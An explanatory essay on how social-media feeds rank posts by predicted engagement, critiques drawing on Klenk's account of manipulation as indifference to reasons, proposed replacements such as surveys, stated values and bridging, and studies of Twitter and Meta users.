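# Replacing engagement as the goal of recommender systems: surveys, stated values and cross-group approval

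## How engagement ranking works and what its critics want replaced

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and LinkedIn all use one for their feeds, and most large platforms first show the items a user is most likely to react to. Instagram and Twitter (now X) adopted this kind of ranking in 2016, and Reddit in 2021.

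The industry calls those reactions engagement, meaning the recorded actions that users take on an item, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly. The paper came out of a daylong workshop of 18 people, with seven major platforms represented, and also draws on leaked Facebook documents. A recommender system's ranking objective is the quantity that engineers set it to maximize when it orders items. Critics, some of them inside the companies, think predicted engagement is a poor objective and have been building and testing others. Following one request through the system helps show what they would change.

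### From a few thousand posts to one ordered list

X publishes the code behind its "For You" feed, so it is a convenient example. According to X's May 2026 description, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across everything else on the platform. One neural network turns the user and their history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by anyone the user has blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a later release of the code, puts the candidate pool at a few thousand posts.

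Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, takes in the user's engagement history and a candidate post and predicts the probability of each action the user might take on that post. X's May description lists fifteen such actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The blogger counted about sixty predictions in the later code. X also reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so the model learns what makes a post relevant to someone from users' past behavior instead of from engineers' specifications.

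The system then has to turn many probabilities into one number, and it does this with a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The weights are positive for actions that X treats as good signs and negative for blocking, muting and reporting. The system then adjusts some of the scores. According to the blogger, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, while a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. Finally, the system sorts the posts by score and sends the top 50 to a last check for spam, violence and similar content. Only 35 reach the screen, and the extra posts allow for those the check removes.

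Facebook's short-video feed follows the same outline. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a lightweight model that cuts the inventory to between 10 and 100 reels, and heavier models that then make the predictions used in a "relevance score". Meta says reels with more predicted value for the viewer appear higher, but the predictions it lists are all about what the viewer will do: how long they will watch, whether they will finish, and whether they will like the reel, hide it, ask to see less of its kind, or move on to the next one.

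Companies set the weights by judgement, and the weights vary widely. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed a Business Insider analysis of X's August code, which listed these weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and 20 for copying the post's link. Those numbers are already out of date. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's commentary on the release of early December 2026, gives 0.708 for a like and says the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The company has made such changes before. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the company had already revised an earlier published formula once since its release.

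The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out. So the claim made after the August release that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong, even though the weight on a report was 468 times the weight on a like. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the total, and negative feedback is very rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

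### Three posts and a score

Suppose a user who cycles to work opens a feed, and the system has three posts to rank. The first is a friend's photos of a new flat. The second is a stranger's post calling cyclists freeloaders who ought to be taxed off the road. The third is a notice that the bus the user takes home when it rains will skip their stop from Monday. The probabilities and weights in this example are invented, and the weights are simpler than any real platform's: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply, 20 for a share and −40 for hiding the post.

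| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | P(hide) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to cyclists | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Friend's photos | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| Bus notice | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The insult scores 0.02 + 1.20 + 0.60 − 0.80 = 1.02, which ranks it first. The user hardly ever likes such posts and is four times as likely to hide this one as either of the others. But they are also three times as likely to reply to it as to the friend's post, and replies carry a large weight. If asked that evening which of the three posts had been worth their attention, the user would probably rank the insult last.

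An engineer could fix part of this by changing the weights. With hiding at −70, the friend's photos score 0.45 and the insult 0.42, so the photos rank higher. But as long as likes and replies add to the score, no choice of weights can lift the bus notice above the photos, because the user is less likely to like or reply to the notice and equally likely to share or hide it. The user may have more reason to see the notice than anything else in the feed that day, but people don't do much with a bus notice except read it. Ranking it first would require adding a different kind of term to the sum or replacing the sum.

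### What a reaction reveals

Ranking posts by the weighted sum relies on the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want. A revealed preference is one inferred from behaviour. For example, if a user replies to a post, an observer infers that the user wants similar posts. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. The *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, arranges the signals that platforms collect on a scale from revealed to stated preferences. Clicks, reshares and time spent on a post are at the revealed end, and survey answers and user settings are at the stated end.

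The taxonomy also sorts these signals in other ways, two of which matter for the cyclist. The first is how impulsive or deliberative a signal is. For example, people reshare links they haven't opened and like videos they have barely watched. The second is how clearly a signal shows a preference, and most engagement is more ambiguous than clear. People comment on things they enjoy and on things they can't stand, and some follow an account to keep an eye on someone they dislike. Even a friendly reaction can leave it unclear what the person likes. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys likes the event, the artist or the dress.

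Engagement still has some value as evidence, but as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about. It is practical because platforms can collect it from every user all day without interrupting them, whereas surveys take effort to write, return noisy answers and annoy people if sent too often.

### Why platforms rank this way

Convenience is only part of the explanation. Engagement ranking also seems to keep people on the platform. Retention is the term for whether and how often users come back, and companies usually track it by counting the people who are active on a given day or in a given month. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, sets out six observations about the practice, and retention runs through most of them:

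1. Platforms rank content mainly by the predicted probability of engagement.
2. Doing so raises retention over unranked feeds, and long-run retention is the number that company leaders care about most.
3. The most engaging content is often low in quality (clickbait, scams, misleading headlines), and platforms retain more users when they add predictions of quality to predictions of engagement.
4. Sensitive content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech, is often engaging and also brings users back.
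5. Users often prefer that sensitive content, even when a platform asks them directly.
6. Platforms would rather not carry it but don't want to be seen removing it, so they go after it indirectly, through other measures that correlate with it.

The evidence for the second observation comes from experiments that give some users a roughly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public ones. In a Facebook test reported in 2018, time spent had dropped 3% after ten days and was still dropping when the test ended. Over three months in 2020, semi-chronological feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they viewed about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

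These effects are large, but they are effects on time spent and posts viewed, not on whether users come back. The evidence on retention is mostly the word of workshop participants, several of whom reported long-running company experiments in which chronological feeds lost users. The normal feed in these tests also contained many terms besides predicted engagement, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters. The experiments therefore show that the whole production system beats something close to newest-first, but not how much of the gain comes from predicted engagement. They also don't measure effects on the people who write the posts.

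Showing the newest posts first is a weak alternative to engagement ranking, and few of the critics discussed here want to go back to it. In the 2020 tests, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* adds that it can reward people for posting constantly.

Short-run engagement is an imperfect proxy even for the companies' own goal of retaining users. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to maximize a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose over the long run. When YouTube later demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of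 users. After a month that group was viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else.

Platforms rely heavily on engagement partly because of how they make decisions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company's overall goals from the metrics that decide whether a new feature launches. Launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, which is too short for the YouTube or Facebook reversals to show up. Finding the weights that would maximize retention is a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution, because it would take many large, long experiments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which spoke with platform designers and product managers, reports that most platforms run few tests longer than a business quarter. It also found that staff targets are often tied to engagement, especially where revenue comes from advertising.

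Measuring retention better would fix some of this, but would not settle whether retention is the right goal. The Knight-Georgetown taxonomy lists long-term retention among the clear signals, but in later commentary the institute urges companies to stop assuming that engagement, short-term or long-term, is a suitable stand-in for value to the user. The later position is safer, since people return to things out of habit or because their friends are there.

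### The complaint, and three kinds of replacement

Critics object that the score reflects only how likely a person is to react to a post. Whether the person has any reason to look at the post affects its ranking only if that reason changes how likely they are to react.

This criticism applies whether or not people like what they engage with. Sometimes they dislike it, and audits have found engagement ranking amplifying hostile posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 X users and found that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts at odds with a user's stated values than posts in line with them. But Cunningham's fifth observation is that platforms that asked users about sensitive content were often disappointed to hear that they liked it. In both cases, the ranking would have been the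 same whatever the users said. The philosopher Michael Klenk has built an account of manipulation around this kind of indifference to people's reasons.

The proposed replacements fall into three families. The first uses surveys. A platform asks a small sample of people a short question about a particular post, such as "Is this post worth your time?", which Facebook has used. It then trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and adds the prediction to the weighted sum. If the cyclist had a 0.7 chance of saying yes to the bus notice, 0.5 to the photos and 0.1 to the insult, a weight of 5 on that answer would put the notice first, with a score of 3.55 against 3.10 for the photos and 1.52 for the insult. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they already used such surveys, and researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council describe working with Meta employees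 on a Facebook feed that responds to participants' feedback. The second family ranks posts by values that users name or instructions that they write. The team behind the X study has built a browser extension that, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), re-orders a feed by the user's self-stated values. The third, bridging-based ranking, rewards posts for approval from people who otherwise disagree. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform, gives more visibility to posts that are rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics.

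## Setting the test: what it takes for a ranking to respond to reasons

Surveys, stated values and cross-group approval each give the ranker a new number to maximize, but that number can be an imperfect proxy, just as engagement is. A platform could become very good at predicting which posts people will call worth their time without showing them better posts. Distinguishing a real replacement from another proxy requires a standard that is not based on clicks or survey answers. One such standard comes from the philosophy of manipulation.

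### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing, wanting or doing something. For example, the cyclist has a reason to read the notice because the bus will skip her stop from Monday. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal through means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. Klenk calls this the indifference view.

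The aim need not be anyone's intention. Klenk gives the example of a website that makes a subscription hard to cancel. The design's function is to lock customers in, and that function explains why the site looks as it does, whatever any particular designer had in mind. In the same way, a recommender system's function can be to keep people engaged. Klenk describes YouTube's "watch next" system as having a goal and being free to reach it by any means. If an extremist video is the most likely to keep someone watching, the system offers it for that reason, regardless of whether the video shows that person any reason to watch. This description simplifies a real feed, but it fits the part of a ranking score that comes from predicted engagement.

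Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counts something as "revealing reasons" if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognize those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do that as well as a written argument can.

Someone can give people good reasons and still manipulate them. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions and knows she can't win on that issue. She has pollsters find out what concerns voters, adopts the most popular positions whether or not she agrees with them, and argues for them well. Once elected, she pursues the emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular positions may have been correct. In that case the voters acted on good reasons, yet Green manipulated them, because she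 picked her arguments only for the votes they would bring. Klenk retells a similar case and adds that a trickster who learned that voters were rational and well informed would switch to rational arguments and would still be manipulating them.

Current definitions of manipulation in AI safety don't handle Green's case well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from persuasion by honest and rational arguments. Green fits partly in each category, because her voters don't know what she is after but her arguments are rational. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. Green does neither, and a recommender does nothing deliberately, so this definition excludes both. The indifference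 view covers both.

Philosophers have not agreed to define manipulation as indifference to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* also describes accounts that define it as hidden influence, trickery or pressure, and the view that no definition can capture every case. A test for feeds doesn't need to settle that debate, because critics of engagement ranking object to its indifference to users' reasons, whether or not "manipulation" is the right word for it.

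On Klenk's view, good outcomes don't settle whether an influence is manipulative. Klenk discusses a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants what is good for them, but chose the placement because it works, and it works whether or not anyone sees a reason to eat salad. By the same logic, a feed that maximized its users' wellbeing could still be indifferent to their reasons. The label "manipulative" also describes the influencer rather than the effect on the target. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, and treats whether the target has been manipulated as a separate question. Calling a feed manipulative therefore doesn't establish what it does to people.

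Klenk's papers disagree about whether a sincere but failed attempt to reveal reasons is manipulative. *Interpersonal Manipulation* requires non-manipulative influence to use a method that would in fact reveal reasons, so a well-meant explanation that baffles everyone would count as manipulation. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, looks only at motives, so a failed attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative, but an influence that has some other aim and happens to reveal them is. The later version seems fairer to people but is less useful for judging feeds, since a sincere ranking that gets users' reasons wrong does them little good.

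A standard for rankings therefore has to cover what a ranking does as well as why. Here, a ranking objective is reason-sensitive if the ranking it produces changes when the user's reasons for seeing an item change. This standard is weaker than Klenk's ideal in that a feed can meet it without the user ever learning why the right post is on top, but stricter in that good intentions are not enough.

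### Wanting, endorsing and having reason

What a user has reason to see is easy to confuse with what the user wants to see, or with what the user would approve of after some thought. The example of the cyclist shows how these can differ.

At midnight the cyclist reopens the thread that calls cyclists freeloaders. They feel drawn to read it but don't endorse that desire, and the next morning they wish they had gone to sleep. Gorin describes a similar case in which someone is on the way to a play when their companion triggers their compulsion to check the stove. The person turns back, against their own considered judgement.

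People can also be mistaken in what they endorse. Suppose the cyclist has a sore knee and decides, after careful thought, to follow an account that posts stretching routines because its author seems to be a physiotherapist. The author isn't one, and the stretches make this kind of injury worse. Following the account is sensible given what the cyclist believes, but the facts give them reason to avoid it. Gorin makes the same distinction between what is rational given a person's attitudes and what the actual reasons support.

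Suppose the maker of the cyclist's bike then recalls the front fork because it can crack. The cyclist muted the maker long ago and, if asked, would say they want no company posts in their feed. They neither want the recall notice nor endorse seeing it, but they have more reason to see it than anything else on the platform.

A fully informed cyclist would presumably endorse seeing the recall, so perhaps people would endorse what they have reason to see if they were fully informed. But platforms can only collect endorsements from people with the information they have now, and the recall is useful because the cyclist hasn't heard about it.

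Engagement mostly measures what people want, while a survey can get closer to what they endorse if the question makes them stop and think. No platform measures reasons directly, so every ranking objective is a proxy for them. The practical question is how closely a given proxy tracks those reasons, and for how long.

### Four tests

The counterfactual test below and most of the origin test come from Klenk's work. The pressure and correction tests go beyond it because Klenk asks why someone chose a particular means of influence, whereas a ranking objective may run for years and shape the behaviour of the people who post.

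| Test | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Would the rank change if the user's reasons vanished but the predicted reaction stayed? | Klenk's counterfactual conditions, applied to ranking |
| Origin | Does the platform keep the measure because it tracks reasons, or because it raises retention? | Klenk's tentative proposal about motives, applied to companies |
| Pressure | Does the link to reasons hold once the ranker maximizes the measure? | An addition to Klenk |
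| Correction | Can users contest the result by giving reasons? | An addition to Klenk |

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes the typical manipulator as thinking that they would have chosen the same method even if it had not shown the other person their reasons. The counterfactual test starts from this thought. Klenk applies it to push messages from the meditation app Headspace. On Klenk's definition, the messages are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to increase use of the app even if the messages had given users no reason to be mindful. Klenk later called counterfactual analysis only an "initial idea" for putting the view into practice, so the test described here is one way to develop it.

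Suppose that on Sunday evening the bus company drops its plan and the cyclist's stop stays. The old notice is still online and the cyclist hasn't heard the news. They no longer have a reason to read the notice, and it would now mislead them. But they are exactly as likely as before to like it, reply to it, share it or hide it. Its score is a weighted sum of those predicted reactions, so it stays at 0.05. A ranking by predicted engagement alone must therefore fail the test.

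A test of the replacements should hold predicted engagement fixed and check whether the new measure changes. If the test instead held fixed the number the ranker sorts by, every ranker would fail, even a perfect one. In a reason-sensitive system, the predicted 0.7 chance that the cyclist would call the bus notice worth their time would fall once the stop was safe. It would stay at 0.7 if the model had learned only that this user says yes to posts about local transport. An auditor could run a version of this test with pairs of posts that have equal predicted engagement, one current and the other out of date.

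A platform might pass the counterfactual test only because tracking reasons currently serves its interests. The origin test checks whether it would keep tracking them if that changed. Klenk suggests that the motive to reveal reasons need not be the only or even the main one, but should be robust enough that the influencer would choose the same means across a range of circumstances. Manipulators may have the motive too, but they drop it too easily when something else works better. Klenk offers this tentatively and admits that it leaves open whose motives count inside a company. Still, if function can stand in for intention, an outsider can look at what a company does, and especially at which measures it keeps when they work against its interests. Meta's choice of a survey question that predicts return visits puts the company roughly in the position of Green, who picked a respectable message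 to win votes.

On Klenk's 2023 reading, a feed that serves people well is still manipulative if the motive behind it is wrong. That seems too strict as a judgment of the feed, since a cyclist who gets the right bus notice has little to complain about. The origin test is more useful for predicting whether a measure will last, since a company is likely to drop one it keeps for retention once it stops helping. But evidence of motive is hard to get, because companies usually don't publish the decisive experiments and launch decisions.

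A link between a measure and people's reasons can be real and still break once a ranker sorts everything by that measure and creators learn what it rewards, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The pressure test is meant to catch this. Klenk notes that the attention economy encourages creators to pick a cruder or more controversial picture over another, without any ill will on their part. One of Gorin's other cases shows a danger for measures that rest on trust. Someone who intends to tell an enormous lie in two months prepares for it by giving sensible advice, making sound arguments and stating facts that are easy to check. Each contribution looks excellent on its own, so a ranking that rewarded accounts for a record of worthwhile posts would promote this one before the lie. (In Gorin's story the liar has to leave the country first and never tells the lie, but Gorin still counts the good advice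 as manipulation.) A pass in a small trial is therefore weak evidence, and the counterfactual test needs repeating after the measure has been live at full weight for some time.

The correction test is needed because any measure will miss some reasons, as most would miss the recalled fork. Users who have information the system lacks should be able to enter it. Tapping "not interested" doesn't allow this, because the system records the same reaction whether the user found the post false, stale or dull. Choosing between feeds doesn't allow it either. EDRi's *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026), a complaint by a network of digital rights groups under the EU's Digital Services Act, asks that YouTube make the choice of recommender system directly accessible. That would be useful, but switching feeds doesn't change the one a user leaves. To pass the correction test, a platform would have to let the cyclist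 report that the stop is back, and then move the notice down because the report is true, preferably for the other passengers as well.

This is the most demanding test. Someone has to check the reasons people give, and organized groups will submit false ones in bulk. A platform that accepted every stated reason would respond well to corrections but would be easy for these groups to manipulate.

### Whose reasons count

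The word "reasons" is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories which define manipulation by its effect on how people track reasons must specify which reasons count, such as objective or subjective, moral or prudential, among several other kinds. Klenk also leaves the exact nature of the ideal open. Applying the idea to a feed also requires choosing between the reasons of the person scrolling and the reasons that people share across groups.

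Klenk's definition concerns the target of the influence, which suggests that the test should focus on the individual. The bus notice fits this focus because it matters a great deal to a few hundred passengers and not at all to anyone else. A ranking that rewarded only approval from opposed political camps would be unlikely to promote the notice or the recall.

Looking only at individuals' reasons leaves out the reasons they have as a group, though. If a false rumour about a local election spreads among one party's supporters, each of them may have little personal use for a correction, since a single vote rarely decides anything. But the town as a whole has good reason to want both parties' supporters to see the correction. Klenk approves of an argument by another philosopher, Wang, that manipulation is partly a collective problem because it hampers people's ability to deliberate together,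 and that society has a duty to build algorithmic systems that support that ability.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social roles, that these standards should differ between systems, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on them. Applied to feeds, this suggests that neither the individual's reasons nor shared reasons should decide every case. The individual's reasons should decide for the bus, the bike and the friend's new flat. Shared reasons should also count for posts about public disputes, where what readers come to believe affects other people. Even there, approval from both sides is only evidence of a shared reason, because two camps that agree on little else can both enjoy the same false story about a third.

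### Is every pleasant recommendation manipulative?

A platform suggests a song or a funny cat video because people will like it, and revealing reasons doesn't seem to play a part. If the indifference view counts all such suggestions as manipulation, it fails to capture what originally worried people about feeds.

Klenk grants that the indifference view risks counting too much as manipulation. *Rethinking Manipulation* ends by calling it a key challenge to avoid classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and *(Online) Manipulation* accepts that very many ordinary sales would qualify, since sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons. This is a problem for Klenk because *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) faults a rival definition for covering too much and so overburdening designers with requirements. The same paper gives dressing up for a job interview as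 an example of influence that doesn't look like manipulation, but most applicants choose a suit because suits work, so the indifference view appears to count them as manipulative too.

Klenk's main reply is that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents manipulate small children and lovers manipulate each other, often with nothing to apologize for. On this account, an influence is either manipulative or not, but how bad it is depends on the setting. The cat video can therefore be manipulative without being blameworthy. This also weakens the complaint against engagement ranking, because critics must now argue separately that indifference is bad in a feed.

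A better reply is that pleasure is a reason. A video's being funny is a reason to watch it after a long day, and since Klenk allows feelings to reveal reasons, laughing at it can be a way of responding to that reason. The tests pick out something narrower than pleasure. Suppose the cyclist has grown sick of cat videos but still can't stop once one starts. If the videos keep their rank, the ranking depended on how hard it is to stop watching. If they drop, it depended on the cyclist's enjoyment, and the original recommendation was both pleasant and sensitive to reasons.

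Klenk's older *(Online) Manipulation* would make the objection much more serious. It suggests that machines that cannot grasp causality, let alone what makes something a reason, may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. Every recommender would then be manipulative whatever its objective, and the objection could not help distinguish a good replacement for engagement from a bad one. The claim about machines is now out of date, and Klenk's view does not depend on it. If a system's function determines whether it manipulates, its makers can give it the function of showing people what they have reason to see, and the remaining question is whether they have done so.

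### Are preferences not enough?

The other objection, from the opposite side, is that talk of what users "really" have reason to see seems to invite platforms to overrule them. On this view, it would be safer and more respectful to find out what people prefer and give them that.

The first difficulty is finding out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers on recommender systems presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. Machine-learning researchers often make the inference from choice to preference with a model called Boltzmann rationality:

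P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes a choice c rises with its expected utility, E[U(c)], which represents how much they value what the choice will bring. The parameter β measures how reliably they pick what they value. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the option they value most. The cyclist was three times as likely to reply to the insult as to the friend's photos. If we treat the replies as a choice between the two posts and set β to 1, the model assigns the insult an expected utility ln 3, or about 1.1 units, higher than that of the photos.

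The same replies also fit a person who prefers the photos and reliably picks what they like least, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves the formula unchanged. Such a person is implausible, but the data don't rule them out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler models of human choice doesn't rule out such interpretations either. Inferring a preference from behaviour requires assumptions about how people choose wrongly, and those assumptions have to come from something other than the behaviour.

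Asking people avoids part of this problem. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the results shift with time and context, which makes preferences a poor final target for a system with a broad role. Adding up many people's preferences may also produce a total that doesn't track what is good for them or what they could accept. The paper surveys a wide range of such arguments, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they don't aim to prove any one thesis decisively. Recommender systems are only one of the paper's examples, and the argument that preferences are constructed is the one that applies to them best.

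The worry about overruling people still stands, and it should limit what platforms do. Users' preferences are some of the best evidence a platform will ever have about their reasons, and usually much better evidence than its staff's opinions. A company that pushed posts on users because it had decided the posts were good for them would be repeating the cafeteria manager's mistake. The argument supports treating preferences as evidence that can be wrong, and giving people ways to explain the reasons for them. The cyclist muted the bike maker because they were tired of adverts. That reason didn't apply to a recall notice about a cracked fork, so a platform that knew the reason could block the adverts and still show the recall.

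## Choosing what to ask users

A platform can ask users whether a post was worth their attention. Asking is worthwhile only if the answers differ from what the platform could already infer from their clicks, and it improves a ranking only if that difference moves the ranking closer to what users have reason to see. Whether the answers meet these conditions depends heavily on which question the platform asks.

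### Why people scroll for longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. The host can't tell which the guest wants just from how much the guest has eaten.

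Their model splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if it appeals, moves straight on to the next. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to leave whenever an item fails to hook the impulsive self. It gets something out of the items until it has had enough, and from then on each further item only costs it time. Four numbers describe the situation:

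- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the same time would be worth spent elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The expected length of a session, in items, and its expected net value to the reflective self are then:

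length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the overrun. If the value would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero. Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. In the table, moreishness increases and everything else stays fixed.

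| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

If a platform tried increasingly moreish content, its sessions would double in length, and then the user would leave. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and it may be why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. Sessions of nine items could also come from content that has no moreishness but that the user wants more of (q = 8/9). Those sessions would be worth 9 to the user instead of 1, and the platform couldn't distinguish the two cases by session length.

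The platform in this model tries to make users happy but fails because it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness. Greed doesn't cause the mistake, so a charity would make it too, as would a browser extension that re-ranked someone's feed based on their activity.

In this model, content that makes people want more can still be worthwhile. A funny video can keep the impulsive self watching and please the reflective self too. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. For example, someone might sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody showed them the short one that would have been enough.

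Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out where engagement can be trusted. If the changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, the platform can keep learning from behaviour. If they lower satisfaction, it should rely on behaviour less. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the nine-item session with p at 0.8, the difference is four items. Eliminating that difference would be a poor goal, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

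All of this is theory, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. But the cyclist thought carefully and still followed a bogus physiotherapist, and a survey that always captured those preferences would repeat such mistakes.

### What each question measures

Platforms have tried many questions about single posts. The last column of this table is a guess at how the cyclist's bus notice would do on five of them.

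| Question, in substance | What it measures | The bus notice |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want more or fewer posts like this? | Wishes for the future feed | Unclear, since one notice is enough |
| Was this worth your time? | Value, looking back | Well |
| Does this match your interests? | Fit with the user's usual topics | Badly |
| How likely are you to come back for more like this? | Intention to return | Badly |
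| What did you think of this? | Satisfaction | Middling: useful, but bad news |

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions at Meta, which asked users whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests and whether they would come back for more. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put each question to a separate sample of users in 18 countries, directly after a recommended video, and collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. Answers about coming back had a correlation of 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about worth, which means the latter two measures share about 40% of their variation. These correlations compare people's average answers within a type of video, which reduces noise, so answers about a single video would probably agree less.

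The relationship between the questions varied consistently with the video's topic. For videos about learning, motivation or DIY, the intention to come back was more closely associated with time well spent (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it was more closely associated with interests (0.65) than with time well spent (0.51). Meta's researchers favour the question about coming back because it best predicted whether people opened the app the next day. That is sensible for a company that wants return visits, but it would do little for the bus notice.

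Small changes in wording matter too. At a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held with platform staff, several participants said they had often seen large differences between answers to whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. Others found it hard to get users to give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. It is easy to say that a post was "worth your time", and in practice the question doesn't separate posts that were somewhat worth it from posts that were very much worth it. YouTube has used a scale with one negative option and four positive ones, rising to "absolutely outstanding".

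Asking about satisfaction with the platform as a whole avoids singling out posts, but changes to the ranking barely affect the answers. Facebook's switch to ranking by "meaningful social interactions" was one of the biggest changes it has made to its feed, yet in a 2018 test it raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. An engineer choosing between two weights would learn very little from this measure.

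Companies can also abuse their choice of wording. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can test questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Demoting posts that scored poorly may well have been right. But when a company picks a question because the answers match its existing measures, those answers are not independent support for its decision.

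### What Twitter users said about their own timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for people with what the same people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. They could answer yes, no or indifferent.

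The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the newest-first one, in standard deviations of the newest-first timeline.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
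| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

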